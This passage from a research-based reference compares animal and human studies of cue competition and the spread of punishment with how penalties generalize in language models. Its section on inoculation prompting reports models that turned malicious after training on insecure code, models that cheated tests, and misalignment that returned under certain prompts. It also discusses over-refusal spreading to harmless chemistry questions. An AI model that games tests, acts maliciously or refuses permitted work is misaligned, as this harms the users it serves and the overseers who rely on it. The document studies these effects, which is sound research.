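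Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that current theories do specify a condition for blocking. They predict it mainly between cues of different senses, such as a light and a sound, and 10 of the 15 experiments had used two cues of the same sense. Maes and colleagues responded in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Soto's argument also leaves the other five failures unexplained. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) raised other objections, including the salience of the cues, the use of several test trials and the reliance on a single kind of control group. These may well explain the failures, but if so many choices can make blocking disappear, it is a poor basis for predicting the behavior of a learner as different as a language model.

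Overshadowing has exceptions too. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments in which it shrank with longer training, longer cues, closely spaced trials or a cue that only loosely predicted the outcome. The result for longer training contradicts the table, where the gap between the light trained with the noise and the light trained alone is still growing after 50 trials.

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats then received shocks, and others became ill from X-rays or a toxic salt. Afterwards, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and sound. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but drank water paired with the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

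The taste was the better cue for one punisher and the light and sound were better for the other, so neither was more salient overall. The Rescorla–Wagner formula can't describe this because it gives each cue a single α, whatever the outcome. It needs a separate value for each pairing of cue and outcome, and those values have to come from the animal's evolution or earlier experience. A language model has also learned a great deal before any new training, so Garcia and Koelling's result is at least as relevant to it as Kamin's.

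### Colored shapes in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for cue competition in neural network agents. The agents processed images and moved through small mazes to reach an object, such as a red cross. Each object had one of three colors and one of four shapes, which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal. This gave 108 training sequences, and they later added 190 that included irrelevant objects.

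To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They tested each of 276 pairs 100 times, and many pairs included colors or shapes the agent had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to estimate a single score for each object, the scores predicted the favored object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

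Shape usually mattered more than color. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. The shape paired with red affected what these agents learned about red, as overshadowing would predict. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

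The second round of training produced something close to blocking. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Prior learning outweighed salience, since the cross was the most salient shape. Values from the first round also tended to persist. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue things and diamonds.

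Neural networks sometimes lose their ability to learn new things after long training, and Brown and Young mention this as a possible connection. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a general loss of learning ability should matter whether or not two goals share a feature. Reversing the order of the goals made a large difference when they shared a feature but little difference when they didn't.

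Brown and Young took inspiration from Rescorla and Wagner for a method that predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence alone. They assume that an object's value v is the sum of contributions from its color and shape, and that the chance p of reaching it, if it is the only object in the maze, is exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). Each simulated training step then changes the contributions in proportion to

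(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

where τ is a constant. The first factor equals τ(1/τ − v), which is the Rescorla–Wagner error with λ set to 1/τ. The features share it because v is their sum. The factor p(1 − p) has no counterpart in the original formula, and it makes learning slow when an agent almost always or almost never reaches the object.

Brown and Young also used the data to estimate how readily the agents learned about each feature. With their estimates and a starting value of zero, red gets about 56% of the final value of a red diamond but about 33% of the final value of a red cross.

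This method picked the agent's preferred object in 87.7% of the cases where the preference was clear. A version that considered only the last goal was right in 77.3%, so earlier training clearly matters. But a version that treated both goals as if they had been learned at the same time reached 87.1%. Blocking depends on order, so it can account for only a small part of the differences between agents, even though it is easy to see in particular cases. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so individual comparisons, such as red diamonds against red crosses, could partly reflect chance.

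These agents never received a penalty for choosing an object. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, regardless of which objects were nearby. The experiment therefore shows that features compete to become goals, but it leaves open whether they compete in the same way to become things an agent avoids.

Cues might also compete within a single prompt, through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that one attention design, DeltaNet, updates its memory of the prompt by exactly the Rescorla–Wagner formula. Small trained models with this design showed some blocking, while standard softmax attention and designs without an error term showed little or none. This learning happens while a model reads, with its weights fixed, so the results don't predict how a penalty changes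 the weights. During training, cues can share an error whatever the attention design. Qiao notes that the Rescorla–Wagner formula is the same as a 1960 formula for training simple networks to reduce their errors.

### Inoculation prompting

The most direct evidence on cue competition in language models comes from inoculation prompting, a method that researchers developed for another purpose. Training examples often teach a model something unwanted along with the intended skill. In October 2025, two groups working on the same idea proposed changing the training prompts to include an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, while leaving the answers unchanged. They remove the instruction after training, and the trait then appears much less often than if the instruction had never been used.

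In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on math problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

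They then tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated topics. In three such cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost removed the malice, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, reported similar results for four other problems. In one, they trained a model only on programs that cheated by returning the exact answer a test expected. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training.

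Both groups trained models to imitate example answers. The experiments show how a model connects a trait with one part of its situation or another, but they involved no penalties.

### Is it overshadowing?

An instruction that appears in every training example resembles Mackintosh's loud noise. On this view, the model associates Spanish with the instruction and learns little about speaking Spanish elsewhere, so removing the instruction removes most of the Spanish. Any fixed and noticeable instruction should then have the same effect, and removing it should weaken every trait in the training data.

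The two groups offer a different explanation. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish a high probability, so training has little left to change. This is essentially Kamin's explanation of blocking. The meaning of the instruction, which the model learned earlier, plays the role of the noise. The explanation implies that an instruction will work only if it describes the trait, and only on that trait.

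Wichers and colleagues put their version into an equation:

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produced)

The part in brackets has the same form as λ − ΣV. The factor k is the fraction of the change made with the instruction present that remains when the instruction is absent, which helps to separate the two explanations. If an instruction overshadowed the rest of the prompt as the noise did the light, with saliences of 0.4 for the instruction and 0.1 for the rest, k would be 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the instruction had no such effect, k would be 1. Wichers and colleagues measured k for 32 combinations of traits, training answers and instructions, and found it consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

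Several other results also favor blocking:

- For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the flaws worked. A nearly identical one that left them out did not, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols.
- Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined.
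- Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with the user's wrong answers, even though the training examples contained both.

Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment equivalent to Kamin's, though they don't call it that. They first taught a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Including "You are Bob" in the prompt during this second stage limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which Tan and colleagues can't explain. Without the first stage, such a prompt had no effect, so the protection came from what the model had learned about the name.

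Blocking also covers the case where the instruction produces more of the trait than the training answers contain. The error then changes sign, and training should reduce the trait. Wichers and colleagues saw this happen once, with brevity. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of their project wrote that the method may generally work this way, with the instruction making the model behave worse than the training data so that training doesn't strengthen the bad behavior.

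But blocking does not easily explain other findings. In the experiment with cheating programs, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, so by this measure they did not already predict cheating, as blocking requires. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found similarly that its instructions often failed to elicit the bad behavior in tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refused. Blocking could still apply if an instruction made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in samples. Neither group measured this in these cases.

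Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, provide the best evidence for overshadowing. They repeated and extended seven of the earlier experiments, adding irrelevant statements as controls, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In five of the seven, at least one irrelevant statement suppressed some trait. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant statements made the traits spread more, and one experiment was inconclusive. The real inoculation instructions also weakened traits that the researchers wanted to keep.

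Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings. The wanted traits mostly recovered, but the unwanted ones usually did too. For insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the benefit entirely. So a good part of the effect depended on repeating the same words in every example, not just on the instruction's meaning. They caution that rephrasing may also have interfered with the intended mechanism, and they ran each condition only once, on fairly weak models. They still believe that inoculation mainly affects the targeted trait when it works well.

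Their results seem to conflict with a k close to 1, possibly because the amount of training differed. Wichers and colleagues measured k after training on about 1,700 examples. Riché and Warncke used about 10,000 in a similar experiment, and found that irrelevant statements suppressed traits more as the number of examples grew. The table for the noise and the light shows the same trend. In animals, however, experiments have found that longer training reduces overshadowing, so in this respect the models behave more like the formula than like the rats.

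Neither blocking nor overshadowing is a sufficient explanation alone. Blocking better explains why inoculation suppresses one trait and mostly spares the others, which is what makes it useful. Overshadowing explains the loss of wanted traits and the effect of irrelevant statements. Garcia and Koelling found that rats connect illness with taste faster than with light. A model may likewise connect cheating with an instruction about cheating faster than with "Answer in English". The instruction could then overshadow other cues selectively even if it produced no cheating before training. Riché and Warncke suggest something similar, but nobody has measured how quickly a model forms such connections.

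### Bringing the trait back

The explanations also differ about what remains in the model. If the instruction prevented the model from learning the trait, little of the trait should be recoverable. If the model instead learned to connect the trait with the instruction, the trait should return when the instruction or anything similar to it appears.

Misalignment can return after inoculation when the model is given certain instructions. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against emergent misalignment and then tested them under many different instructions. The share of misaligned answers was 1.2% with no instruction and 48.1% with the original "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The second figure exaggerates the hidden learning, because the instruction asks for malice and the model may simply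 be obeying. Harmless instructions make a better test. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for other harmless instructions given to inoculated versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes three models in which strong inoculation reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Part of the protection remained when the instruction was present. This is evidence against cue competition as the full explanation, because if the instruction had merely taken over the learning from the other cues, restoring it should have brought the trait back in full.

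Kwon and colleagues studied which instructions bring a trait back, which is a question about a generalization gradient. They compared two measures of distance from the original instruction. One used the meaning of the text, as measured by a separate model. The other used hidden states, the numbers inside the trained model just before it begins to answer. For misalignment, hidden states predicted the ranking of the instructions better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two models, against 0.67 and 0.51 for the text measure. For an inoculated habit of writing in capitals, the hidden-state correlations were 0.90 and 0.92, while the text measure did slightly worse than chance.

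This partly supplies the map of distances between prompts that is needed to make predictions from animal gradients. But the map comes from the trained model, so a developer could draw it only after training. Kwon and colleagues also used the layer of the network where the correlation was highest, and they point out that a correlation doesn't show that similar hidden states cause the trait to return.

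Discrimination training seems to narrow the effect, as it did for pigeons. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes models trained on data in which 5% of the examples lacked the unwanted trait. When those clean examples came with an ordinary prompt instead of the inoculation instruction, the trait leaked less on average, and using varied ordinary prompts reduced the leakage further. From this contrast, the model learns to associate the trait with the instruction rather than with prompts in general.

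Suppressing a behavior also doesn't determine what the model does instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, which a model has to do once it stops agreeing.

Researchers have begun to test inoculation in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has done so in a study of reward hacking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting worked better than the paper's own alternative when models trained on two tasks at once, although misalignment varied greatly between runs. Training in these experiments includes penalties, but the experiments test how to stop a model from learning a rewarded trait too broadly. To test penalties in the same way, researchers could add a fixed phrase to every penalized prompt, then measure how much of the suppression remains without the phrase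 and how much the phrase causes in harmless prompts.

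## Experiments on how punishment spreads to other stimuli

Punishment can only reduce a response the animal already makes. An experimenter therefore has to train the response with food first, and food training produces its own generalization gradient. Suppose a pigeon earns food by pecking a yellow-green key, then gets shocked for pecking it, and afterwards pecks very little at an orange key. The effect of the shocks may have spread to orange, or the bird may have pecked little at orange even before the shocks.

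### One punished color among seven

Honig and Slivka (1964), in *Stimulus generalization of the effects of punishment*, avoided this problem by rewarding pecks at every color they planned to test. They trained three pigeons to peck a key that showed seven wavelengths in random order, from 490 nm (blue-green) to 610 nm (orange), until the birds pecked about equally at all of them. Then they began to shock the birds briefly for pecking at the middle wavelength, 550 nm. Pecks at all seven wavelengths still earned food.

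At first, pecking slowed across a broad range of colors. As testing continued, the birds increasingly distinguished the punished color from the rest, and the gradient grew steeper. When the shocks ended, pecking recovered at every wavelength, and two of the three birds again pecked equally at all seven.

Honig and Slivka thought that two processes had shaped the gradient. The shock's effect spread to similar colors, and the birds also learned that the other colors were safe, because they kept pecking at those colors and getting food without shocks. This made the test a form of discrimination training. The broad early gradient is therefore the better measure of how far punishment spreads by itself, since the steep later one also reflects what the birds had learned about the unpunished colors. For a language model, the early gradient is the relevant one unless training also rewards good answers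 to prompts similar to the penalized ones.

Three birds is a very small sample, and they may not all have responded the same way. Doughty, Doughty and colleagues (2007), in *Stimulus control of punishment effects*, judged that the color controlled the slowdown in only one of them. They also noted that the experiment had no comparison condition in which shocks came regardless of pecking. Without one, some of the suppression could be due to fear of the color rather than to punishment of the peck.

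### Punishment with nothing to compare it to

If safe colors steepened the gradient, birds that never experience a safe condition should have a flatter one. Honig (1966), in *The role of discrimination training in the generalization of punishment*, tested this with three parallel lines on the key. The pigeons first learned to peck equally whatever the angle of the lines. One group then received shocks for pecking when the lines were vertical, but not when the key had no lines. Two other groups also received shocks but had no chance to learn such a difference.

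Honig measured the gradients while the birds were recovering from punishment. The group that had been able to compare the two conditions pecked least at vertical lines and more at lines at other angles. The other two groups had flat gradients. Honig concluded that a stimulus comes to control the effect of punishment only if the animal learns that some conditions bring punishment and others don't.

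The safe condition was a key without lines, so the birds had no evidence that tilted lines were safe. They still pecked more at tilted lines than at vertical ones. Jenkins and Harrison had found the same kind of gradient in birds that got food for pecking during a tone but not during silence. The gradient was steeper when the unrewarded condition was a tone of similar pitch instead of silence. Punishment might work the same way, but none of Honig's groups had lines at a nearby angle as the safe condition.

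The design may exaggerate the flatness, because all the birds had first learned that the angle made no difference to food, which could have taught them to ignore it. An animal without that training might show some gradient even if it never experienced a safe condition. The flatness also shows only that the birds treated the angles alike, and they might still have pecked normally in a different box.

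Suppose developers penalize a model for helping with dangerous chemistry and include no contrasting examples, such as chemistry questions it should answer. Honig's result suggests that refusals would then increase about as much on questions far from the penalized ones as on questions close to them, at least along any dimension the model has had no reason to treat as important. Adding some ordinary harmless prompts to the training should produce a gradient, with refusals increasing less on more distant questions, and adding harmless chemistry questions should make that gradient steeper.

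A preference pair doesn't provide this contrast by itself, because it compares two answers to the same prompt. Honig's birds performed the same act in two situations and got shocks in only one. The equivalent for a model is a direct, helpful answer that is rejected for a harmful prompt and chosen for a harmless one.

The prediction is also weaker for a language model than for a bird shown lines. A model has been trained on a lot of text in which dangerous and harmless chemistry appear in different contexts, so it may already treat the difference as important, as Guttman and Kalish's pigeons may have done with color.

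### Fear of a tone

Hoffman and Fleshler (1964), in *Stimulus aspects of aversive controls*, measured how fear of a signal spreads. While pigeons pecked a key for food, a tone came on occasionally and ended with an unavoidable shock. A second group also heard another tone that never ended with a shock. Hoffman and Fleshler then played various tones and recorded how much each one slowed the pecking.

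By Church's definition, this isn't punishment, because the shock didn't depend on pecking. The birds slowed down out of fear, though they gained nothing by it. Unavoidable shock has no close counterpart in reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, because deducting the same amount from every answer leaves the differences from the average unchanged.

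The birds that had heard only one tone produced a symmetrical gradient around it. Their gradient may have differed from Honig's flat ones because the shocks came at the end of the tone and never during silence, which gave the birds a contrast. The group with a safe tone produced a lopsided gradient, but without the peak shift that Hanson found with food.

All the tones suppressed pecking less as testing went on, and the gradient became much steeper in both groups. In a second experiment, Hoffman and Fleshler gave shocks unconnected to any tone to the birds that had learned about the safe tone. The gradient came back, still lopsided. So the tones had kept some of their power to suppress pecking, and the effect of the safe tone had lasted too.

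Gradients can steepen even when animals have no chance to compare stimuli, so the steeper gradient does not necessarily mean that the pigeons learned to tell the tones apart, which was the explanation for Honig and Slivka's birds. In *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS*, an experiment with food and 30 pigeons, some birds had a long period of unrewarded exposure to the training stimulus, a vertical line, before the test with other angles. Their gradients were steeper than those of birds that went straight to the test.

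Another, simpler possible explanation is that pecking can't fall below zero. Suppose each unit of fear removes 1% of normal pecking, so that 100 units stop it altogether. If the training tone produces 200 units, a nearby tone 150 and a distant one 110, the bird stops pecking during all three and its gradient is flat. Once each fear has faded by half, pecking is at 0%, 25% and 45% of normal. The gradient now looks steep, although the three fears are in the same proportion as before.

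Strong punishment can therefore hide a gradient. The same could happen with a model that refuses every question in a test. Counting refusals would make the training seem to have spread equally to all the questions, even if the model came much closer to answering some than others. Researchers studying models have an advantage over Hoffman and Fleshler, because they can read the probability of a refusal directly from the model.

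### Monkeys that worked for food and safety

Hearst (1962), in *Concurrent generalization gradients for food-controlled and shock-controlled behavior*, compared behavior controlled by food and by shock in the same animals. Monkeys learned to pull a chain for food and to press a lever to avoid shock, both under a bright light. As Hearst moved the brightness away from its training level, chain pulling declined much faster than lever pressing. A study with rats gave the same result.

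Both gradients became much steeper after training in which different brightnesses had different consequences, though lever pressing still spread further. After more testing with all the brightnesses, both were steeper again and the difference between them had almost disappeared.

The monkeys looked at the same lights whether they were pulling or pressing, so poor eyesight can't explain why one gradient was broader. A more likely explanation is that some mistakes had worse consequences than others. An unnecessary press or chain pull wasted only a little effort. Failing to pull in the right light lost the monkey at most some food, but failing to press when necessary could bring a shock, so it made sense to keep pressing when in doubt.

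Hearst's experiment tested shock avoidance, which is nearly the opposite of punishment because the threat of shock makes the monkey press a lever more often. It therefore doesn't show that punishment spreads further than reward. Shock avoidance may still be a good comparison for refusals, because a refusal is something the model writes, and training often raises its probability directly by labeling it the chosen response. In that respect, a refusal is more like the monkey pressing the lever than the pigeon not pecking. If the comparison holds, refusals should spread widely at first and narrow with enough contrasting experience.

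### When the shock is its own signal

If every peck at an orange key brings a shock, a bird can tell when pecking is dangerous without using the key's color. It can peck once, feel the shock and stop until the key changes. Its overall pecking rate will be low when the key is orange and normal when it is another color, just as if the bird had learned about orange.

Doughty and colleagues describe an experiment that Ronald Weisman published in 1975, in which this seems to have happened. Pigeons earned food by pecking a green key. When a white line crossed the key, pecking still earned food, but every peck also brought a shock. Weisman then tested the birds with the line by itself and gave no shocks. They pecked slowly at first, so the line had some effect, but they soon pecked quickly. When he shocked pecks at the plain green key, the birds slowed down only after the first shock.

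Azrin's experiment with the blue and orange key, described at the start of this reference, had a different result. Only some pecks under orange brought shocks, but pecking under orange stopped almost immediately and completely, while pecking under blue stayed the same or rose slightly. After the shocks ended, the birds still left the orange key alone for several sessions, so the color must have been enough to stop them. Azrin also ran a version in which shocks came regardless of pecking. These shocks slowed the birds only slightly, so fear of the orange light can explain only a small part of the result.

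Doughty and colleagues reviewed 67 experiments on punishment and discrimination. The stimulus that came before the response clearly controlled the suppression of responding in five experiments, and the punisher itself clearly did in seven. The other 55 were ambiguous. Many had no comparison with shocks that came regardless of the response, and many punished every response without reporting whether the animal slowed down before or after the first punishment.

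Because the review used strict criteria, an ambiguous result is not necessarily a negative one. About 20 of the ambiguous experiments would have counted in favor of the preceding stimulus if they had included the missing comparison. But all five clear cases used electric shock, four used pigeons, and none used people. About 80% of the 67 experiments date from before 1990, so newer work is unlikely to settle the matter soon.

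### Lost points and the length of a line

Psychologists who study punishment in people often take away points that are worth money. O'Donnell and Crosbie (1998), in *Punishment generalization gradients with humans*, used this method to try to reproduce Honig and Slivka's result. They prepared ten horizontal lines, ordered by length, and made neighboring lines too similar for people to tell apart. They first confirmed that rewarded responding produced generalization gradients with these lines. People then pressed a lever for points while each of the ten lines appeared, and they lost points immediately after every press when line 6 was on the screen.

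Pressing fell at line 6 and rose by a similar amount at each of the other nine lines. People could not distinguish line 6 from lines 5 and 7 by sight, so they must have used the loss of points to tell when further presses would lose them more.

O'Donnell and Crosbie then tried to make the loss less useful as a signal. In one experiment they deducted the points only when line 6 left the screen, and in another they punished only some of the presses. Neither change produced a gradient. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Stimulus control of human punished behavior*, O'Donnell (1997) obtained a gradient only by combining ordinary discrimination training with a deduction at the end of the whole session. O'Donnell concluded that when the punisher signals punishment, every other stimulus becomes irrelevant.

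This resembles overshadowing, with the punisher as the more noticeable cue, although people lost points after the first press and not at the same time as they saw the line. A person still has to press once to find out whether pressing loses points, but loses little if only one press is punished. This may explain why people who could lose points immediately had so little reason to study the lines.

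*Stimulus control and generalization of point-loss punishment with humans* (O'Donnell, Crosbie and colleagues, 2000) reported two experiments with delayed point deductions. People first earned points by pressing while a line of one length was on the screen. Then a line of another length appeared, and each press also lost them a point. In the last stage of training, the researchers moved the deductions to the end of the session. People earned the same amount of money in points under both lines, but they pressed less under the punished one.

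The first test used ten lines, with the punished one in the middle and the safe one near one end. Everyone pressed least around the punished line and more toward the safe end. This could have been an ordinary reward gradient, with pressing falling as lines became less like the safe one. The second experiment therefore added more lines beyond the safe one, where a reward gradient would also have reduced pressing. People didn't press less at these lines, so the gradient came from the punishment.

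A language model in ordinary preference training is closer to the people who lost their points at the end. The penalty comes after the answer and doesn't appear in the text the model reads while writing, so the model can't use it as a signal to stop. This makes control by the prompt easier to obtain than it was with the lever. Training on multi-step tasks may be different, because an error message or a failed test can appear in the model's text before it finishes.

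The point-loss experiments don't show whether people pressed less at lines similar to the punished one because they confused the two or because they expected similar lines to have similar consequences. Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, distinguished between these explanations in 140 people. Participants saw a flower-like shape of medium spikiness, which was followed by a recorded scream 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They then rated how likely a scream was after each of nine shapes, ranging from rounder to spikier.

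Verra and colleagues first measured how well each person could tell these flower shapes apart, then spaced the shapes so that the person could distinguish neighboring ones either 60% or 80% of the time. People differed in how much they carried over the expectation of a scream to shapes they could distinguish from the one paired with it. They also differed in the pattern they assumed. Some expected a scream most from the paired shape, while others expected it increasingly toward one end of the range, as if spikier flowers were always more dangerous. People who were generally more anxious generalized more, and carrying over the expectation explained this better than confusing the shapes did.

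### Fear that follows categories

All the gradients so far came from varying one physical property, such as wavelength, pitch, brightness or length. Prompts rarely differ in only one way, and the differences that matter are usually in their meaning. A request for a poison recipe may share almost no words with a request for help hiding a body, yet developers want a model to treat them alike. Experiments on learned fear in people come closer to this, although most give a shock after a picture rather than punish a response.

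Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011), in *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, showed 26 volunteers 40 pictures of animals and 40 of tools, each only once. Half of the volunteers received a shock to the wrist with 20 of the animal pictures and none of the tool pictures. For the other half, it was the reverse. The researchers adjusted the shock for each person to feel annoying but not painful. They left out snakes, knives and other threatening pictures so that neither category would be frightening at the start.

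No picture appeared twice, so participants couldn't predict a shock by remembering a particular picture. During each picture, they rated their expectation of a shock from 0 to 10. Their ratings for the two categories diverged within the first 20 pictures. The 24 people with usable skin readings also sweated more, a sign of arousal, in response to the category with shocks. It made no difference whether that category was animals or tools.

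The next day, the volunteers took a surprise memory test. They recognized more pictures from the shocked category with high confidence. Within that category, they remembered pictures shown without a shock about as well as those shown with one, so the effect on memory had spread to the whole category.

Dunsmoor and colleagues point out that appearance may have influenced the results, since pictures of tools contain more straight lines than pictures of animals. They used fish, birds and insects as well as four-legged animals to make this less likely. Each person also received shocks with 20 different members of one category and saw 40 safe members of the other, so the experiment shows more about how quickly people can learn a category from many examples with a clear contrast than about how far the effect of a single bad experience spreads.

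Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, created new categories for their experiment. Participants learned to match abstract figures with one another until they had two groups of four figures with no natural connection. They then received an electric shock with one figure from the first group but not with one from the second. They also began to expect shocks after the other three figures in the first group, and their skin responses to those figures rose.

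When the researchers stopped the shocks and kept showing the original figure, fear of the whole group declined. But showing a different member of the group without shocks did not reduce fear of the original one. If penalties worked the same way, developers could teach a model to answer a harmless question without undoing the penalty on a harmful one in the same category. However, four abstract figures are very different from questions about chemistry, and training a language model may not produce the same asymmetry.

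Fear doesn't always spread between associated stimuli. Cooper, Hennings and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic structures facilitate threat memory integration throughout the medial temporal lobe*, tested a more indirect association in 35 people. Participants saw pictures of animals with one shape, such as a circle, and pictures of tools with another. Then only one of the shapes came with shocks. When participants later saw new animals and tools, their average skin responses to the two categories did not differ reliably. They also didn't expect more shocks from the category linked to the shape that came with shocks, and in the first test they expected slightly fewer.

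Whether fear appeared to have spread depended on the measure. Participants' stated expectations did not show the change, but they remembered the earlier pictures from that category better. The amygdala and the hippocampus, two brain regions involved in fear and memory, also responded more strongly to new members of the category in the first test.

Responses can also decline gradually as stimuli differ in meaning, as they do with color. Alcalá, Martínez-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of emotional valence on generalization gradients*, trained Spanish students with one unpleasant word and one pleasant word, such as "dementia" and "hug". One word was usually followed by a shock and the other never was, and the researchers varied which word was paired with shock. The shocks were fictitious, so the students predicted them but had no reason to fear them. The students then judged five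 new words that lay between the first two in pleasantness. Among the 106 students in the analysis, expectation of shock fell steadily as the words became less like the one paired with shock.

The same students did the task with striped patterns tilted between 0° and 90°, and the two gradients had similar slopes. The distances between words came from other people's ratings, so they were known before the experiment, unlike the distances on Shepard's maps. Developers could likewise have people rate prompts before training a model on any of them.

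But pleasantness was also the obvious difference between the two training words. If both had been unpleasant, but one was a noun and the other an adjective, the students might have sorted the same five test words by part of speech.

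## Experiments on how punishment changes unpunished responses

Punishing an act in one situation can make the same act more frequent in another. Psychologists call this increase contrast, and they call a decrease in unpunished responding induction. O'Donnell and Crosbie's volunteers showed contrast. They pressed less at the line where pressing lost them points, and more at each of the other nine lines. Honig and Slivka's pigeons showed induction at first, when shocks for pecking at one color slowed their pecking at many others. O'Donnell found both contrast and induction in the experiments that used loss of points as the punishment.

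The unpunished response can also be a different act in the same situation. A rat that stops pressing a lever does something else instead, and the new behavior may be no more desirable.

### Induction and contrast

In 1962, Dale Brethower and George Reynolds reported an experiment in which pigeons pecked for food under two alternating stimuli, and pecks under only one of them brought shocks. The birds then pecked faster under the other stimulus, an effect called contrast. Later experimenters found contrast in rhesus monkeys that pressed a bar to avoid shocks, so it doesn't require food. In an experiment with four people, unpunished responding was still rising after as many as 36 sessions.

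An increase in the unpunished response is hard to interpret if that response is also being reinforced more often. *Schedule Interactions Involving Punishment with Pigeons and Humans* (Crosbie, 1997) therefore kept the rate of reinforcement for the unpunished response constant when testing for contrast and induction.

Church describes an experiment on rats by Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady that helps to explain induction. The rats pressed a lever for food, and in some sessions a signal came on for three minutes. For one group, every press during the signal brought a shock. The other group received two brief shocks of the same strength as the signal ended, whatever they were doing. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal. But in sessions with no signal and no shocks, the rats given unavoidable shocks pressed less than the rats shocked only for pressing.

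The rats with unavoidable shocks crouched, froze and defecated, while the punished rats kept starting to press and then stopping short. This suggests that fear causes much of the induction. However, the two groups did not receive the same number of shocks at the same times, and according to Church, no experiment of this kind had matched the shocks in this way.

Church concluded in 1963 that psychologists still had to work out when punishing one response weakens related responses, strengthens them or leaves them unchanged. The evidence suggests that unpunished responding tends to fall early in training and when shocks come regardless of the response. It is more likely to rise later, once the animal has learned what brings the shock and when. If language models followed the same course, they would refuse more harmless prompts soon after the first penalties, but after longer training with contrasting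 examples they might refuse fewer than before the penalties began.

### Gerbils with paper to shred

Dunham (1971), in *Punishment*, proposed measuring several of an animal's activities at once instead of a single response, and tried this with nine gerbils. Each spent 30 minutes a day in a small chamber with food, water and adding-machine paper. They spent most of the time shredding paper, less eating and the least drinking. Together these activities took up about 25 of the 30 minutes.

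The experimenters then punished three gerbils for shredding, three for eating and three for drinking. Each gerbil received a mild shock when it started the punished activity and another every two seconds until it stopped. The shocks provoked a new activity, biting the metal bars of the floor.

Dunham proposed two rules for predicting how punishment changes an animal's activities. The activity that leads to shock most often or most quickly should fall below its normal level. The activity most often followed by no shock, or by the longest time without one, should rise above its normal level. Only one activity can fit the second rule, so only one should rise.

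In all nine gerbils, the punished activity declined and exactly one other activity rose above its earlier level. Paper shredding increased in all three gerbils punished for eating, and bar biting increased in all three punished for shredding. Of the three punished for drinking, two shredded more paper and one bit the bars more.

Eating was the next favorite activity after shredding, but it did not increase when the experimenters punished shredding. These results rule out the simplest explanation, that an animal turns to its next favorite activity. Dunham's explanation is that biting came right after a shock, so a safe interval reliably followed it.

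Dunham's rule is less successful at predicting whether biting or shredding will increase. Some gerbils at first bit the bars more than they shredded paper, but it was shredding that eventually increased. The rule uses both frequency and time, and doesn't specify which matters more when the two give different predictions. The experimenters also didn't record biting during the first punished session for four of the nine animals, so they couldn't check how often those gerbils had bitten the bars without being shocked for it.

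The fixed length of the session explains part of the effect. Three activities nearly filled it, so when one declined, something else had to increase, even if it was only sitting still. Language models face a stricter constraint, since their probabilities for all possible outputs must add up to 100%. But the time limit doesn't explain why only one activity increased, because the gerbils could have spread the free time over everything else they did.

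Dunham also tested two rats that pressed a lever for food and drank large amounts of water between pellets. One rat received shocks for pressing and the other for drinking. The punished activity fell immediately, while the unpunished one was disrupted at first and then rose above its earlier level. Each rat therefore showed something like induction followed by something like contrast. When Dunham later swapped the punished activities, the result was similar, except that one rat's drinking did not stay consistently above its earlier level.

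### Direct weakening, fear or displacement

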